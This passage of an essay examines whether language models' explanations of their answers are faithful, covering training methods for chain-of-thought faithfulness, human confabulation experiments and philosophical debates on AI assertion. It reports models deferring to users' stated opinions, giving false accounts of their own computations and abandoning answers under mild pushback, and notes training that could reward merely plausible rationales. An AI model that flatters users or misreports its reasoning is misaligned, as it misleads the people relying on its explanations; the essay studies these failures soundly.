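If models don't reliably report what drove their answers, developers can try to teach them. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, turned the test of counterfactual simulatability into a training method. With planted cues, it works like this:

1. The researchers take a question and add a cue, such as the user's opinion about the answer.
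2. The model answers the question with and without the cue, writing a chain of thought each time.
3. A second model, the simulator, reads the chain of thought from the version with the cue and predicts the answer to the version without it. If the prediction is right, the chain counts as faithful.
4. If it is wrong, the first model rewrites its chain to state the cue's influence. It gets up to ten attempts to produce a version that leads the simulator to the right prediction.
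5. Training makes the faithful chains more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The researchers then repeat the procedure for up to six rounds.

A model could do well on a simple count of acknowledgements by citing the cue every time. Hase and Potts therefore score the results with √(recall × specificity). Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator identifies, and specificity is the share of other answers that it correctly identifies as not cue-driven. A model that always cited the cue would have a recall of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its score would be 0.

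Training raised gpt-oss-120b's score by 31 to 48 points on four sets of questions. On one set, about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% while false alarms stayed below 3%. The gains extended to cues that hadn't appeared in training. For Qwen3-235B, training beat the best of several prompts by 25 points, although a prompt that described the test did help.

One question concerned a woman who had eaten the last donut after her husband said he was saving it for the morning. The user asked whether this was morally unacceptable and added that he thought it wasn't. Before training, gpt-oss-120b noted the user's opinion but justified its "no" by saying the offence was minor. After training, it wrote that such behaviour is typically judged unacceptable, that it would otherwise answer "yes", and that "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective". It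 still answered "no", so the training had led it to disclose its deference to the user but had not reduced that deference.

The method helped little with cues that argue *against* an option, such as a note marking it as incorrect. These cues also change answers, but training Qwen3-235B on them raised the score only from 53% to 57%. When the altered questions were more varied, for instance with "most" changed to "least", the simulator's accuracy improved by only about two points. Learning to report cues didn't carry over to these questions.

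The method also does not establish introspection. The model might learn to report that an opinion in the prompt swayed it whenever its answer agrees with that opinion against the weight of the evidence. An outsider could apply the same rule. The rule would be good enough for many users, who need a correct report more than an introspective one, but it would be less likely to work for influences unlike those in training.

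### Training a model to describe its computation

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions, using measurements of a model's internals as the correct answers. The questions were of three kinds: what sort of input activates a particular internal feature, how the output changes if someone replaces a piece of internal activity, and whether removing part of the prompt would change the answer. The bank employee asked the third kind of question about the postcode.

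For features of Llama 3.1 8B, they compared explanations by the model itself with those by other models trained on the same task:

| Model that explains | Match with reference descriptions of features | Accuracy on ordinary internal activity |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, its predecessor | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a further-trained version | 77.1 | 46.9 |
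| Llama 3.1 70B, a larger relative (better of two versions) | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| No explainer, only the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Both columns are scored out of 100. The second column is a harder test because the models had trained only on isolated features. On that test, Llama 3.1 8B did far better than the unrelated model and the much larger relative. Li and colleagues found some advantage for self-explanation in all three tasks, which they take as evidence of privileged access. But the predecessor did about as well as the model itself, which fits Song's suggestion that similarity is what matters.

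Training changes the explainer, but the questions are still about the original model, so Llama 3.1 8B learns to describe an earlier copy of itself. Li and colleagues accept this because they want to explain existing models, and a closely related explainer is good enough for that purpose.

### Correcting the report or changing the conduct

In these two projects, researchers mostly tried to make a model's words match its behavior, but they could also change the behavior to match the words. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, propose a framework that covers both. They object that developers usually train models on one response at a time, although many failures appear only when we compare responses. For example, a model that agrees with whatever each user believes can seem sensible in any one conversation.

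Their remedy is to score sets of responses together. Let φ be 0 if the responses are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training would then maximize

L(θ) + λ E[φ],

where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters, L measures how well it does by ordinary standards, E[φ] is its average consistency, and λ sets how much consistency counts. One of the responses may be a description of the model's own behaviour. In that case φ measures whether the model acts as it says it does.

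Suppose the loan model's stated rule is to advise refusal when applicants have been in their jobs for less than six months, but its advice actually depends on the postcode. Training could make the model report that it uses the postcode, or make its advice depend on the length of employment instead. Either change would raise φ to 0. Pres and colleagues call the first self-description and the second self-alignment, and suspect that each makes the other easier.

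Only the first can give the model knowledge of itself. A report expresses self-knowledge only if the speaker would have said something else had she been acting differently. In self-alignment, the statement stays the same whatever the model has been doing, and training changes the model's advice until the statement is true. Suppose a woman says that she never interrupts people, and a friend then plays her a recording of last night's dinner. She learns something about herself if she admits that she interrupts all the time. If she stops interrupting instead, her original statement becomes true, but she didn't know it to be true when she said it.

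A person who changes her behaviour to match what she said is doing something that resembles keeping her word. She treats what she said as a standard, and the mismatch as a fault in her behaviour. A loan officer does the same when he cites the four months and then makes himself apply that standard to the next applicant. The resemblance is only partial in the model's case, since a person keeps her word because she gave it, whereas the developers adjust the model until what it says and what it does agree.

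The bank might well prefer the second approach. A model that openly reports refusing people by postcode is easier to correct than one that hides it, but a model that ignores postcodes is better still. But changing future advice doesn't help an applicant the bank has already refused, and the explanation she received is still false. Also, if the statement that self-alignment starts from describes a bad policy, the model could learn to follow that policy with perfect consistency.

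It isn't always clear whether training has changed the explanations or the answers. When Hase and Potts trained on the more varied questions, the simulator's predictions improved on all four datasets, but on two of them, about everyday ethics and law, they improved even when the simulator couldn't see the chain of thought. On those two, the model's answers had become easier to predict without its explanations becoming more informative. A chain of thought can also influence the answer it explains, because it comes first. "I will adjust my response" may report a leaning the model already had and also lead it to answer accordingly. In the donut case, there is some reason to think the leaning came first, because the model gave the same answer before it learned to write that sentence.

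### How training can reward plausibility

Any of these methods can go wrong if the reward depends on how good an explanation looks. Pres and colleagues warn that plausible rationales easily persuade people, so a model trained on human judgements of consistency could learn to produce them. The model could also avoid contradiction by being too cautious to say anything definite, so Pres and colleagues want developers to reward helpfulness and specificity as well.

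Rewarding correct predictions is safer, because a persuasive explanation gets no reward if it leads the simulator to a wrong prediction. For the more varied questions, Hase and Potts also selected cases in which the simulator and the model disagreed about the correct answer, so that the simulator couldn't succeed just by solving the problem itself. But a false explanation of a computation can lead to the same predictions as a true one. As long as Claude 3.5 Haiku adds correctly, someone who believes that it carries the one will predict its sums perfectly, so counterfactual simulation training would fully reward that explanation even though it is false.

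Training can penalise that explanation only if it takes account of what happens inside the model, and even this may not be enough. Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, describe "causal bypass", in which a trained self-report can rely on signals that merely accompany the state it is about. A driver who judges her speed by engine noise makes a similar mistake when she changes gear. They reduced causal bypass by intervening on the internal signal itself during training. This made reports more accurate, especially on unfamiliar data, but the signals they studied were as simple as the activity of a single neuron, which researchers can alter precisely. Higher-level concepts, such as an applicant's job security, are much harder to isolate and change.

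## Do people explain themselves any better?

Language models' explanations leave out much of what influences their answers, and Claude 3.5 Haiku describes a method of addition that it doesn't use. These failings wouldn't set models apart from people if people's explanations were just as unreliable. Psychologists have been testing those explanations since the 1970s, and several well-known experiments suggest that people often make up reasons without realizing it.

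### Stockings and detergent

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment, presented as a consumer survey, in which interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly. Bortolotti based her three imagined shoppers on this experiment.

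In another study, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later did a word association task. Those who had learned "ocean-moon", for example, were more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could remember nearly all the pairs, but they almost never gave one as a reason for their answers. They said instead that their mothers used Tide or that they liked the box.

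People also reported influences that weren't there. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted nearly the same effect.

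Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain a response by judging what would plausibly cause such a response, much as an outsider would, rather than by remembering how it came about. In their view, these explanations are right when the real cause is also an obvious one. Lindsey and colleagues explain Haiku's false account of how it adds numbers in a similar way.

The experiments have weaknesses, some of which Nisbett and Wilson pointed out themselves. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Position may also have been only one of several causes, in which case a shopper could be right that something else mattered more to her. And the effect shows up only as a pattern across 52 people, so we can't tell which of them were swayed by position. The hint test is better in this respect, because the researchers know what the same model answered without the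 hint.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics have confused the causes of a decision process with the process itself, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might know that she compared the four pairs of stockings and thought the last one the finest, without knowing why it looked finest to her. She would then be like Bortolotti's Sylvia, whose explanation was accurate although her belief about the stockings was false. The survey can't distinguish her from someone who chose by position and then looked for a difference to cite. But even an accurate report of the comparison would omit the fact that moving the stockings would have changed her choice, which may be what a shopkeeper most wants to know.

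### Choosing a home to rent

People do much better when they can see the possible influences on their choices. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had each participant make 100 choices between two homes that varied in nine ways, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given to each attribute. The researchers estimated each person's real weights from the choices and correlated them with the reported weights. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in a study of films. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

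The participants also knew more than an observer could work out from their choices. Morris and colleagues showed other people all of a participant's choices and paid them for accurate guesses about the weights. The observers' average correlation was lower than the participants' by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. Binder and colleagues used a similar comparison with an outsider to test models for introspection.

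About half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high (0.75 and 0.82) when those participants were excluded. A more serious limitation is that participants rated a list of nine attributes chosen by the researchers. An influence that wasn't on the list, such as which home appeared on the right, could have gone unreported without lowering anyone's score. So Morris and colleagues don't refute Nisbett and Wilson. People seem to be good at reporting how they weighed the facts they were considering, but poor at noticing other influences.

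### The chicken and the shovel

Surgeons have treated some patients with severe epilepsy by cutting the corpus callosum, the main bundle of nerve fibres between the two halves of the brain. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, and processes what the person sees on the right. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga recalled an experiment he and Joseph LeDoux did with one such patient. They showed a chicken's foot to the left half of his brain and a snowy scene to the right half, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel.

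A split-brain patient chose a picture of a shovel because the right half of his brain had seen a snow scene. The left half, which controlled his speech, had seen only a chicken claw. *Divergent hemispheric reasoning strategies* reports that when researchers asked why he had chosen the shovel and a picture of a chicken, he replied, "Oh, that's simple". He said the claw went with the chicken, and the shovel was for cleaning out the chicken shed. Gazzaniga attributed this answer to an "interpreter" in the left half of the brain that constantly looks for explanations. Unlike the stocking survey, this experiment leaves little doubt about the real cause of an individual choice.

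It's less certain how much the talking half knew. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis and colleagues (2020) point out that this research rests on a small group of patients, and that surgeons cut different connections in different patients. These patients can report, even in speech, that something appeared on their left and where it was. When a patient in an early study said he had seen nothing, he may have meant that he couldn't identify or name it. The story about the chicken shed is still false, but it comes from a man with an unusual brain, so it doesn't show how often other people invent such stories.

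### Defending a choice they didn't make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues elicited false explanations from people with intact brains in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005). They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed the swap at once in only 46 of 354 cases (13%). Counting those who later said they had noticed something, the figure was at most 26%.

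Judges who didn't know which photographs were swapped rated the explanations for swapped faces as just as confident, detailed and emotional as the others. Some participants cited features that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde, which can't have been why they made the original choice. Others gave reasons that fitted only the face they had really chosen, such as liking her smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman. Johansson and colleagues call the failure to notice the swap "choice blindness". Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, found choice blindness with jam and tea too. Even when the swap was between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam, people detected it no more than half the time.

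The main criticism of choice blindness experiments is that people can notice a swap and say nothing. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) had 41 people choose between photographs on a computer and swapped eight of each person's choices. Participants objected to 56% of the swaps when they happened. Afterwards, the researchers told them about the swaps and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. Together, the objections and later picks covered 92% of the swaps.

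Ten participants had never objected to a swap but correctly identified an average of 6.7 of their eight. Nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. One participant reacted to the first two swaps with remarks like "Huh? I did not choose that" and then gave reasons for the choice anyway. People's pupils also widened more at swapped pictures than at the ones they had chosen, even when they didn't object.

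Of the 41 participants, 30 mentioned the changed pictures before the researchers had told them anything, so most had noticed at least some of the swaps. The later picks alone wouldn't prove that people had noticed at the time, because someone looking over the pairs could remember which picture she had explained, see that she preferred the other, and infer the swap. The swaps were also easier to notice than in the original experiment, since participants had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice and the researchers didn't use a card trick.

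Reluctance to speak up doesn't fully explain the results, though. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that people weren't just afraid to say something odd was going on. In a thesis at Lund University, Vogel found that people still missed some false feedback even when told to look for it. Most likely, choice blindness is real but the early figures exaggerate it. Some participants confabulated, while others knew they hadn't chosen the picture and gave a reason because the experimenter had asked for one, as Bortolotti's Swati did.

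### The same trick on people and models

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tried versions of this experiment on people and language models. The 50 human participants compared pairs of chatbot responses, a common job because developers train models on such judgements. Each participant judged 20 pairs and had to justify some of the choices on a separate page. In four cases, this page showed the response they had rejected, under a heading saying they had selected it.

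Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases (9%). In 34.5% of cases, their justification fitted the response they had originally chosen, so they may have been writing from memory and barely looked at the page. Another 35.5% of justifications were too vague to match to either response ("Good response. I like it"). Only 21% clearly drew on the swapped text. One participant had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's title "morning star" by reference to the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer itself a planet, the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

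For the models, Wu used a conversation. Each of 15 models chose between two responses, A and B, and gave its reasons. The experimenter then replied in one of three ways. Suppose the model had chosen B:

| Condition | The experimenter's reply | How often models went along with A |
|---|---|---|
| Misattribution | Calmly states that the model preferred A and asks what makes A stronger | At most 1.5% of the time for nine models, and between 4.1% and 33.0% for the other six |
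| Pressure | Correctly states that the model preferred B, but adds that A is much better and that the model should reconsider | A median of 91.4% across 13 models |
| Control | Uses the same words as in the misattribution condition, but correctly names B | No rate in the text |

The pressure figure leaves out two models because a coding error had combined pressure with misattribution in their tests. The control is meant to measure how often a model changes its choice merely because someone asks again. Without the control rates, it is hard to tell how much of the switching in the six weaker models was due to the false statement.

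When models did accept the false statement, they could reverse their original judgment. In a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose B and called A "unhelpful and repetitive". When told that it had preferred A, it praised A as focused and clear and complained that B introduced a confusing tangent. It caught the false statement in the other 99 pilot cases.

The 9% of swaps that people caught isn't comparable to the 98.5% or more that the best models caught, because the models' original choices and reasons were still in the conversation. The models could check the experimenter's statement against that text, while people had only their memories and a page that didn't show the two responses side by side. People also saw the wrong response itself, whereas the models saw only the wrong letter. A person with a written record of her choice would surely catch most false statements about it.

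Wu also ran a version in which the models first gave only a letter, without reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false statement 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Wu's summary presents this as evidence that models detect the error by matching text and don't really monitor themselves. But only four of the 15 models became significantly worse, one became better, and six still caught nearly every error. The models could also still see their letter, which is more help than the people had.

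The pressure condition has no human counterpart, so the study can't show whether people would have given in less often. Its result is still the most relevant one for answerability. Models that almost never accepted a false statement about their choice usually abandoned the choice when a user disagreed without giving an argument, even if the challenge was as mild as "I think you should reconsider." Some of this may be reasonable, because many of the pairs were close and another person's opinion is some evidence about which response is better, but it is hard to believe that this justifies changing nine answers out of ten. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may give in less often.

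### What rationalizing might be good for

Schwitzgebel and Ellis think people would reason better if they rationalized less, but Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, thinks the habit can be useful. Cushman considers cases in which a person acts and then makes up beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. Much of what people do comes from habit, instinct or social norms, which can contain useful information that people have never put into words. A person who asks what would make sense of her behaviour may arrive at a true belief or a worthwhile goal that she can use in later reasoning. Cushman calls this a useful fiction because she can benefit from treating the action as if it came from reasoning, even though it didn't.

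Suppose a loan officer has seen many loans go bad and now feels uneasy about certain applications without knowing why. When asked, he says that people in new jobs have insecure incomes. His experience may have taught him exactly that. But if his unease comes from dislike of a neighbourhood, explaining it this way gives him a false belief about what makes a loan risky. *Rationalization and self-sabotage* (2020), a reply to Cushman, argues more generally that rationalization typically damages the understanding of the world that people need for planning. *Rationalization in the pejorative sense* (2020) adds that inventing reasons for a past action isn't the typical form of rationalization, so Cushman's defence applies to fewer cases than it seems to. Cushman gives a good reason to examine rationalizations before dismissing them, but not a reason to trust them.

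In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that people use reasons mainly to justify themselves and persuade others, and to evaluate what others say. In *listeners, not speakers, are the main reasoners*, Levine uses their view to reconcile Brandom with Nisbett and Wilson. If people usually make up their reasons afterwards, speakers rarely reason in Brandom's sense. But Mercier and Sperber hold that people are fairly good at assessing other people's arguments, and their later intuitions come partly from what they have heard and accepted. Levine therefore suggests that the listener is the main player in the game of giving and asking for reasons.

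On this view, it hardly matters whether a person or a model produced an argument, as long as somebody competent evaluates it. That works for a proof but less well for a loan decision, where the reader may not know what the explanation has left out. Judging whether an argument is good also doesn't tell her whether it is why the speaker reached the conclusion. In Hong and Roth's experiment, GPT-4's explanations hardly helped people predict its answers.

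In *Mind-making practices*, Victoria McGeer argues that when people explain themselves and one another in terms of beliefs and desires, they are both describing minds and forming and regulating them according to shared norms. If an officer tells an applicant that he refused her because of her four months in the job, then she, his colleagues and he himself will expect him to apply that reason again. He now has a motive to treat the next applicant the same way, even if the four months played no part in the first refusal. If he does, his false explanation of that refusal becomes a fair guide to his later decisions.

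Choice blindness provides some evidence that this happens. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) asked whether a swap affects later choices, and according to Wu, it does. People later preferred faces they wrongly believed they had chosen. In another study, secretly reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote. These results fit McGeer's theory, but believing that one made a choice may be enough to produce them, even without giving a reason for it. They also show that the process does not inherently favor the truth, since an experimenter's trick can shape later choices too.

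### Does human confabulation excuse models?

One argument in defence of models starts from these findings. People misreport why they did things, yet we still treat them as speakers who give reasons, so misreporting doesn't disqualify models from being treated the same way.

Findings by Grassi and colleagues and by Morris and colleagues make it less clear how often people misreport than the argument usually assumes. But the argument doesn't need a high rate. Nobody thinks a woman who has confabulated about her choice of stockings has stopped being someone who gives reasons. The argument still shows that an unfaithful explanation can be a reason that binds someone.

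However, it gives us no grounds for thinking that models *are* such speakers. A faulty server log can also record the wrong cause of a shutdown, and nobody infers that the log is giving reasons. People must count as reason-givers because of something other than the accuracy of their self-reports, and the argument rests on the unsupported assumption that models have this too.

The argument also doesn't make any explanation more faithful. A false account of why the bank refused a loan misleads the applicant whether an officer or a model wrote it. The human evidence serves only as a standard of comparison. A bank that replaces its loan officers with a model may not be giving up reliable explanations. We can't yet say whether people's or models' explanations are worse, because none of these experiments gave both the same hidden influence to report.

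People may differ from language models in the practice of repair that Muhammad described. Suppose the experimenter shows a participant both photographs and reminds her that she chose the blonde. She can take back what she said about dark hair. If she later repeats that explanation, a friend who saw the experiment can correct her again, and she will be embarrassed because she remembers taking it back.

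This repair depends partly on her circumstances. Nine of Wu's participants never objected to a swap but described the trick in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu notes that the standard process for collecting such judgements has no way to correct them later, so in ordinary work these participants' mistaken endorsements would have stood, even though they knew something was wrong.

A model's lapses might likewise go uncorrected because nobody has arranged to correct them, or because a correction wouldn't last. Its readiness to concede under pressure doesn't show which explanation is right, since a speaker who gives up good reasons as easily as bad ones hasn't corrected anything. To find out, someone would have to show the model that its reason was mistaken, get it to withdraw the reason, and then check whether the withdrawal affected how it assessed the next applicant.

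## Can a model be answerable for a reason?

Suppose the model passes that test by withdrawing its reason when shown the payslip and not relying on that reason again. Some philosophers would still deny that it had ever given a reason, because they think that only someone who can bear responsibility for a claim can make it, and that no machine can bear responsibility for anything.

### The argument from responsibility

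Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, base an argument of this kind on Brandom's theory:

1. To assert something is to perform an act for which one is responsible.
2. Machines can't be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines can't assert anything, and their outputs aren't testimony.
4. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a person vouches for it.

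Most writers on AI ethics accept the second premise, though they disagree about why it is true. Sparrow and Flenady argue that we can hold someone responsible only if we can imagine them feeling remorse, and that we tell remorse from irritation by people's faces and voices. We can't do this with something that looks like a filing cabinet. They add that their argument works with any other explanation of why machines can't be responsible.

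"Responsible" seems to mean different things in the two premises. In the first it means having to justify a claim or take it back, and in the second it means being a proper target of blame and punishment. A woman who reads a misprinted timetable and tells a friend that the train leaves at five is blameless, but she still has to withdraw what she said. A man who never feels remorse can still be shown to be wrong about a train time and have to take back his claim.

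Sparrow and Flenady could reply that people do blame one another for careless claims, and that professionals can be formally punished for gross errors. This shows that claims are open to moral criticism, but not that a speaker must be a fit target for blame to make one. Their argument would also need the premise that machines can't be responsible *for claims*, in the sense of having to defend or withdraw them. But that premise is very close to what they want to prove, so it needs its own argument.

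### What vouching adds

A person vouches for an output when she adopts it as her own claim and accepts that she may have to defend it. Sparrow and Flenady think an output can be useful even if nobody vouches for it. Someone who has watched a machine for years can infer from its output that something is probably true, just as the shopkeeper learns about his tomatoes from Brandom's parrot. But she is relying on her own judgement that the machine is reliable. They think people overlook the difference between an output and a claim someone has vouched for because somebody, such as a manufacturer or a regulator, has usually vouched for a machine long before anyone uses it.

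Suppose the applicant challenges the claim about her four months, and the officer replies, "The model said so." Sparrow and Flenady, borrowing a distinction from the philosopher John McDowell, would call this an exculpation and not a justification, because it may excuse the officer but doesn't support the claim. "The employer gave us the date" is a better reply because it refers the applicant to somebody who can respond to the challenge. If the model can't respond, the officer has to explain why anyone should trust it on such matters.

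A person who vouches for a model doesn't need a full account of how it works. Sparrow and Flenady think it may be enough that someone with a record of sound judgement has found the model reliable over time. The community decides who is qualified to vouch and can revise that decision, as judges do when they depart from a precedent. Sparrow and Flenady also warn that it may be unjust to make a person answer for outputs he had no means of checking.

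The fourth step of their argument goes too far in one respect. A reader who can check a reason herself, such as a step in a proof, doesn't need anyone to vouch for it. Vouching matters for the things she can't check, such as whether the model overlooked something in the applicant's file.

### Is a model still like the parrot?

Brandom's parrot squawks "That's red" but draws no conclusions from it. Sparrow and Flenady concede in a footnote that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and aren't green. But they add that it can't stop when a light turns red, and they think that having a concept may require being willing to act on it. In Brandom's example, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but doesn't really understand what he has said, because he wouldn't think of grabbing a favourite toy and running.

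This part of their case is less convincing now that developers connect language models to other software. A model that reports a damaged file may then restore it from a backup, and one that advises refusing a loan could also close the application. If the parrot fell short because it drew no inferences and did not act on what it said, models no longer fall short in the same way.

Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, add that we expect people who assert something to defend it, explain it, avoid contradicting it a moment later and retract it if it proves unsupported. They think advanced chatbots do all this impressively well. This overrates the models that gave up their answers whenever a user mildly disagreed, but even those models differ from a parrot, which does none of these things. Sparrow and Flenady also write that nobody could hold ChatGPT responsible if it failed to stop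 at the light, but this only restates their second premise.

### Conforming to norms and being bound by them

A more independent argument comes from Sambrotta (2023), in *If God Looked Into AIs, Would He Be Able To See There*. The journal *Nature* and two associations of editors had called for a ban on naming ChatGPT as an author, on the grounds that it can't take responsibility for what it writes. Sambrotta thinks this has a more radical implication, which is that ChatGPT doesn't use language at all. The argument goes roughly as follows:

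1. To understand an expression is to have mastered the rules for making inferences with it.
2. Following a rule takes more than behaving regularly. A speaker learns to do it from other people, who treat her attempts as right or wrong and respond with praise, blame and other sanctions.
3. Machines can't experience anything as a punishment or a reward.
4. So today's models don't follow the rules of language, although future systems might.

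Sambrotta (2026), in *Commentary on "LLMs and the Logical Space of Reasons"*, defends and extends another paper's case against counting models as language users. Sambrotta argues that training teaches a model which words tend to follow which, and that human feedback only adjusts these tendencies. On this account, the model responds to a different kind of norm, a statistical one, rather than having a poor grasp of the norms of inference. Sambrotta proposes calling its outputs "degenerate speech acts", because they have the form of assertions but nobody undertakes the commitments.

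Conforming to a pattern is different from being bound by a norm, but that difference doesn't show which one applies to models. A human loan officer's record also fits many patterns, and inferentialists don't conclude from this that he follows no rule.

Sambrotta's earlier paper also contains an argument that undermines the later one. Its title alludes to Wittgenstein's remark that God could not have looked into our minds and seen whom we were speaking of. Sambrotta takes this to mean that following a rule doesn't consist in having the right inner representations, so no computation inside a machine could amount to following one. But if inner processes can't make something a rule-follower, it is hard to see how a model's inner processes being statistical could prevent it from being one. The later argument then has to rest on how others treat the speaker and how the speaker responds.

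### Does correction in training count?

Arai and Tsugawa (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?*, think that developers already hold models to norms when they train them on human feedback. In the usual method, people compare two responses to a prompt *x* and choose the better one. The developers then train a reward model, a second program that gives each response a score *r*, by minimizing the average of

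−ln σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)),

where *y*₁ is the response that people preferred, *y*₂ is the one they rejected, and σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The result is close to zero when the preferred response scores much higher. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that it produces responses with high scores, without letting it drift too far from its earlier behaviour. Arai and Tsugawa interpret negative feedback as a sanction in Brandom's sense, and they hold that people and models establish together what counts as a correct response.

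One objection is that this gives the model new dispositions without binding it to anything. Arai and Tsugawa answer with a distinction that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. An outsider can describe a community's rules as regularities in its behaviour, while the members regard the same rules as binding. So even if an engineer can describe training as a change in some numbers, norms may still be involved. This is a fair reply, but it requires someone to regard the norms as binding. The people who compare the responses do, but whether the model does is still in dispute. Arai and Tsugawa leave open whether models use concepts in the way Brandom requires.

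Little of a correction reaches the model, because the formula records which response someone preferred but not why. One person may reject an explanation because it gets the applicant's start date wrong, and another because it sounds cold, but both rejections enter the calculation in the same way. The method also doesn't reward truth as such. Arai and Tsugawa note that if raters consistently marked down a model's ethical answers, the model would probably start to produce unethical ones.

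Correction of this kind isn't enough to make something answerable. In *AI assertion*, Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn (2025) imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself. The feedback makes it more accurate, but it is implausible that it asserts anything about the temperature. Butlin and Viebahn conclude that an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that others must also be able to sanction it. According to Williams and Bayne, this means that others keep track of its credibility, that it is sensitive to their doing so, and that losing credibility is bad for it. Butlin and Viebahn think some models may meet the first two conditions but none meets the last, because models have no interests.

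Training does look a lot like pressing the thermometer's button. So does much of a child's early training, since small children learn to say "green" before they can defend a claim about colour. Training can therefore prepare someone to give reasons without being an exchange of reasons. An employee who tells a model that the payslip shows three years is doing something different, because the model can respond to the content of her remark. It can withdraw the claim about the four months and keep the general policy, or ask whether the payslip is genuine.

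It is harder to say whether the model must also mind losing credibility. In Brandom's theory, a speaker who fails to meet a challenge loses her entitlement, and listeners can take that away without hurting her. People usually want to keep their credibility, so they have a motive to be careful. A model would need something that had the same effect on its later claims, but it isn't obvious that this must be a feeling.

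### Between a speaker and an instrument

Some philosophers find it strange to say that chatbots assert things but unsatisfying to deny it outright, so they have looked for positions in between.

One view, known as proxy assertion, is that a machine speaks on someone else's behalf. Philip Nickel compared this to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to the shop for a bag of flour. She makes the request for him. Green and Michel describe a police department that uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and stands behind whatever it issues. On this view, someone else answers for the words, and the machine doesn't have to meet any requirements. The view fits a bank that lets a model write its refusal letters.

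It fits less well when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about medieval history, because it is unclear on whose behalf the chatbot would be answering. Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem. A proxy who reads out a script only passes on another person's claim, but a spokesperson who chooses her own words makes claims herself about what her employer thinks. A chatbot composes its text, which makes it more like a spokesperson, so we still have to ask whether it can make claims. A bank could avoid that question by adopting everything the model writes without reading it first, but it would then be bound by reasons that nobody at the bank had considered.

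In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr objects that the proxy view overlooks whom speakers owe things to. Someone who promises to mow her neighbour's lawn owes it to him, not to the public. Löhr imagines an assistant called Alexa 2.0 that learns its owner's habits. If he orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes him an apology. But suppose the assistant doesn't turn on the oven at six as he asked, and technicians find nothing wrong with the device. Löhr thinks Amazon isn't responsible for the cold dinner, since it sold him a device that makes mistakes while it learns, and no human is responsible either. Löhr concludes that either such devices don't speak or we should extend our concept of responsibility to them, and prefers the second option.

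The oven example shows that a company may decline to stand behind what its product tells people. It doesn't show that the company couldn't do so, or that the assistant must be responsible, since perhaps nobody is. Löhr replies that we have no words for what chatbots do except "said", "promised" and the like. But drivers say that the satnav told them to turn left without expecting it to defend the route.

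*Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) argues that people who talk to chatbots are playing make-believe, treating the chatbot as a character who can speak, much as children treat a cardboard box as a fire engine. This explains why the exchange feels like a conversation even if nobody is on the other side. People can still learn from it by exporting claims from the game into their daily lives, as they do with the readings of scientific instruments. Sambrotta's 2026 commentary is sympathetic to this view. Williams and Bayne object that it treats chatbots like calculators, when chatbots are much closer to being speakers.

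A reason is also hard to treat as make-believe when people act on it. Within the game, the character who cites the four months should concede when it sees the payslip. But the bank's refusal of the applicant is real. When the bank acts on the character's reason, it has to defend that reason outside the fiction, which amounts to vouching for it.

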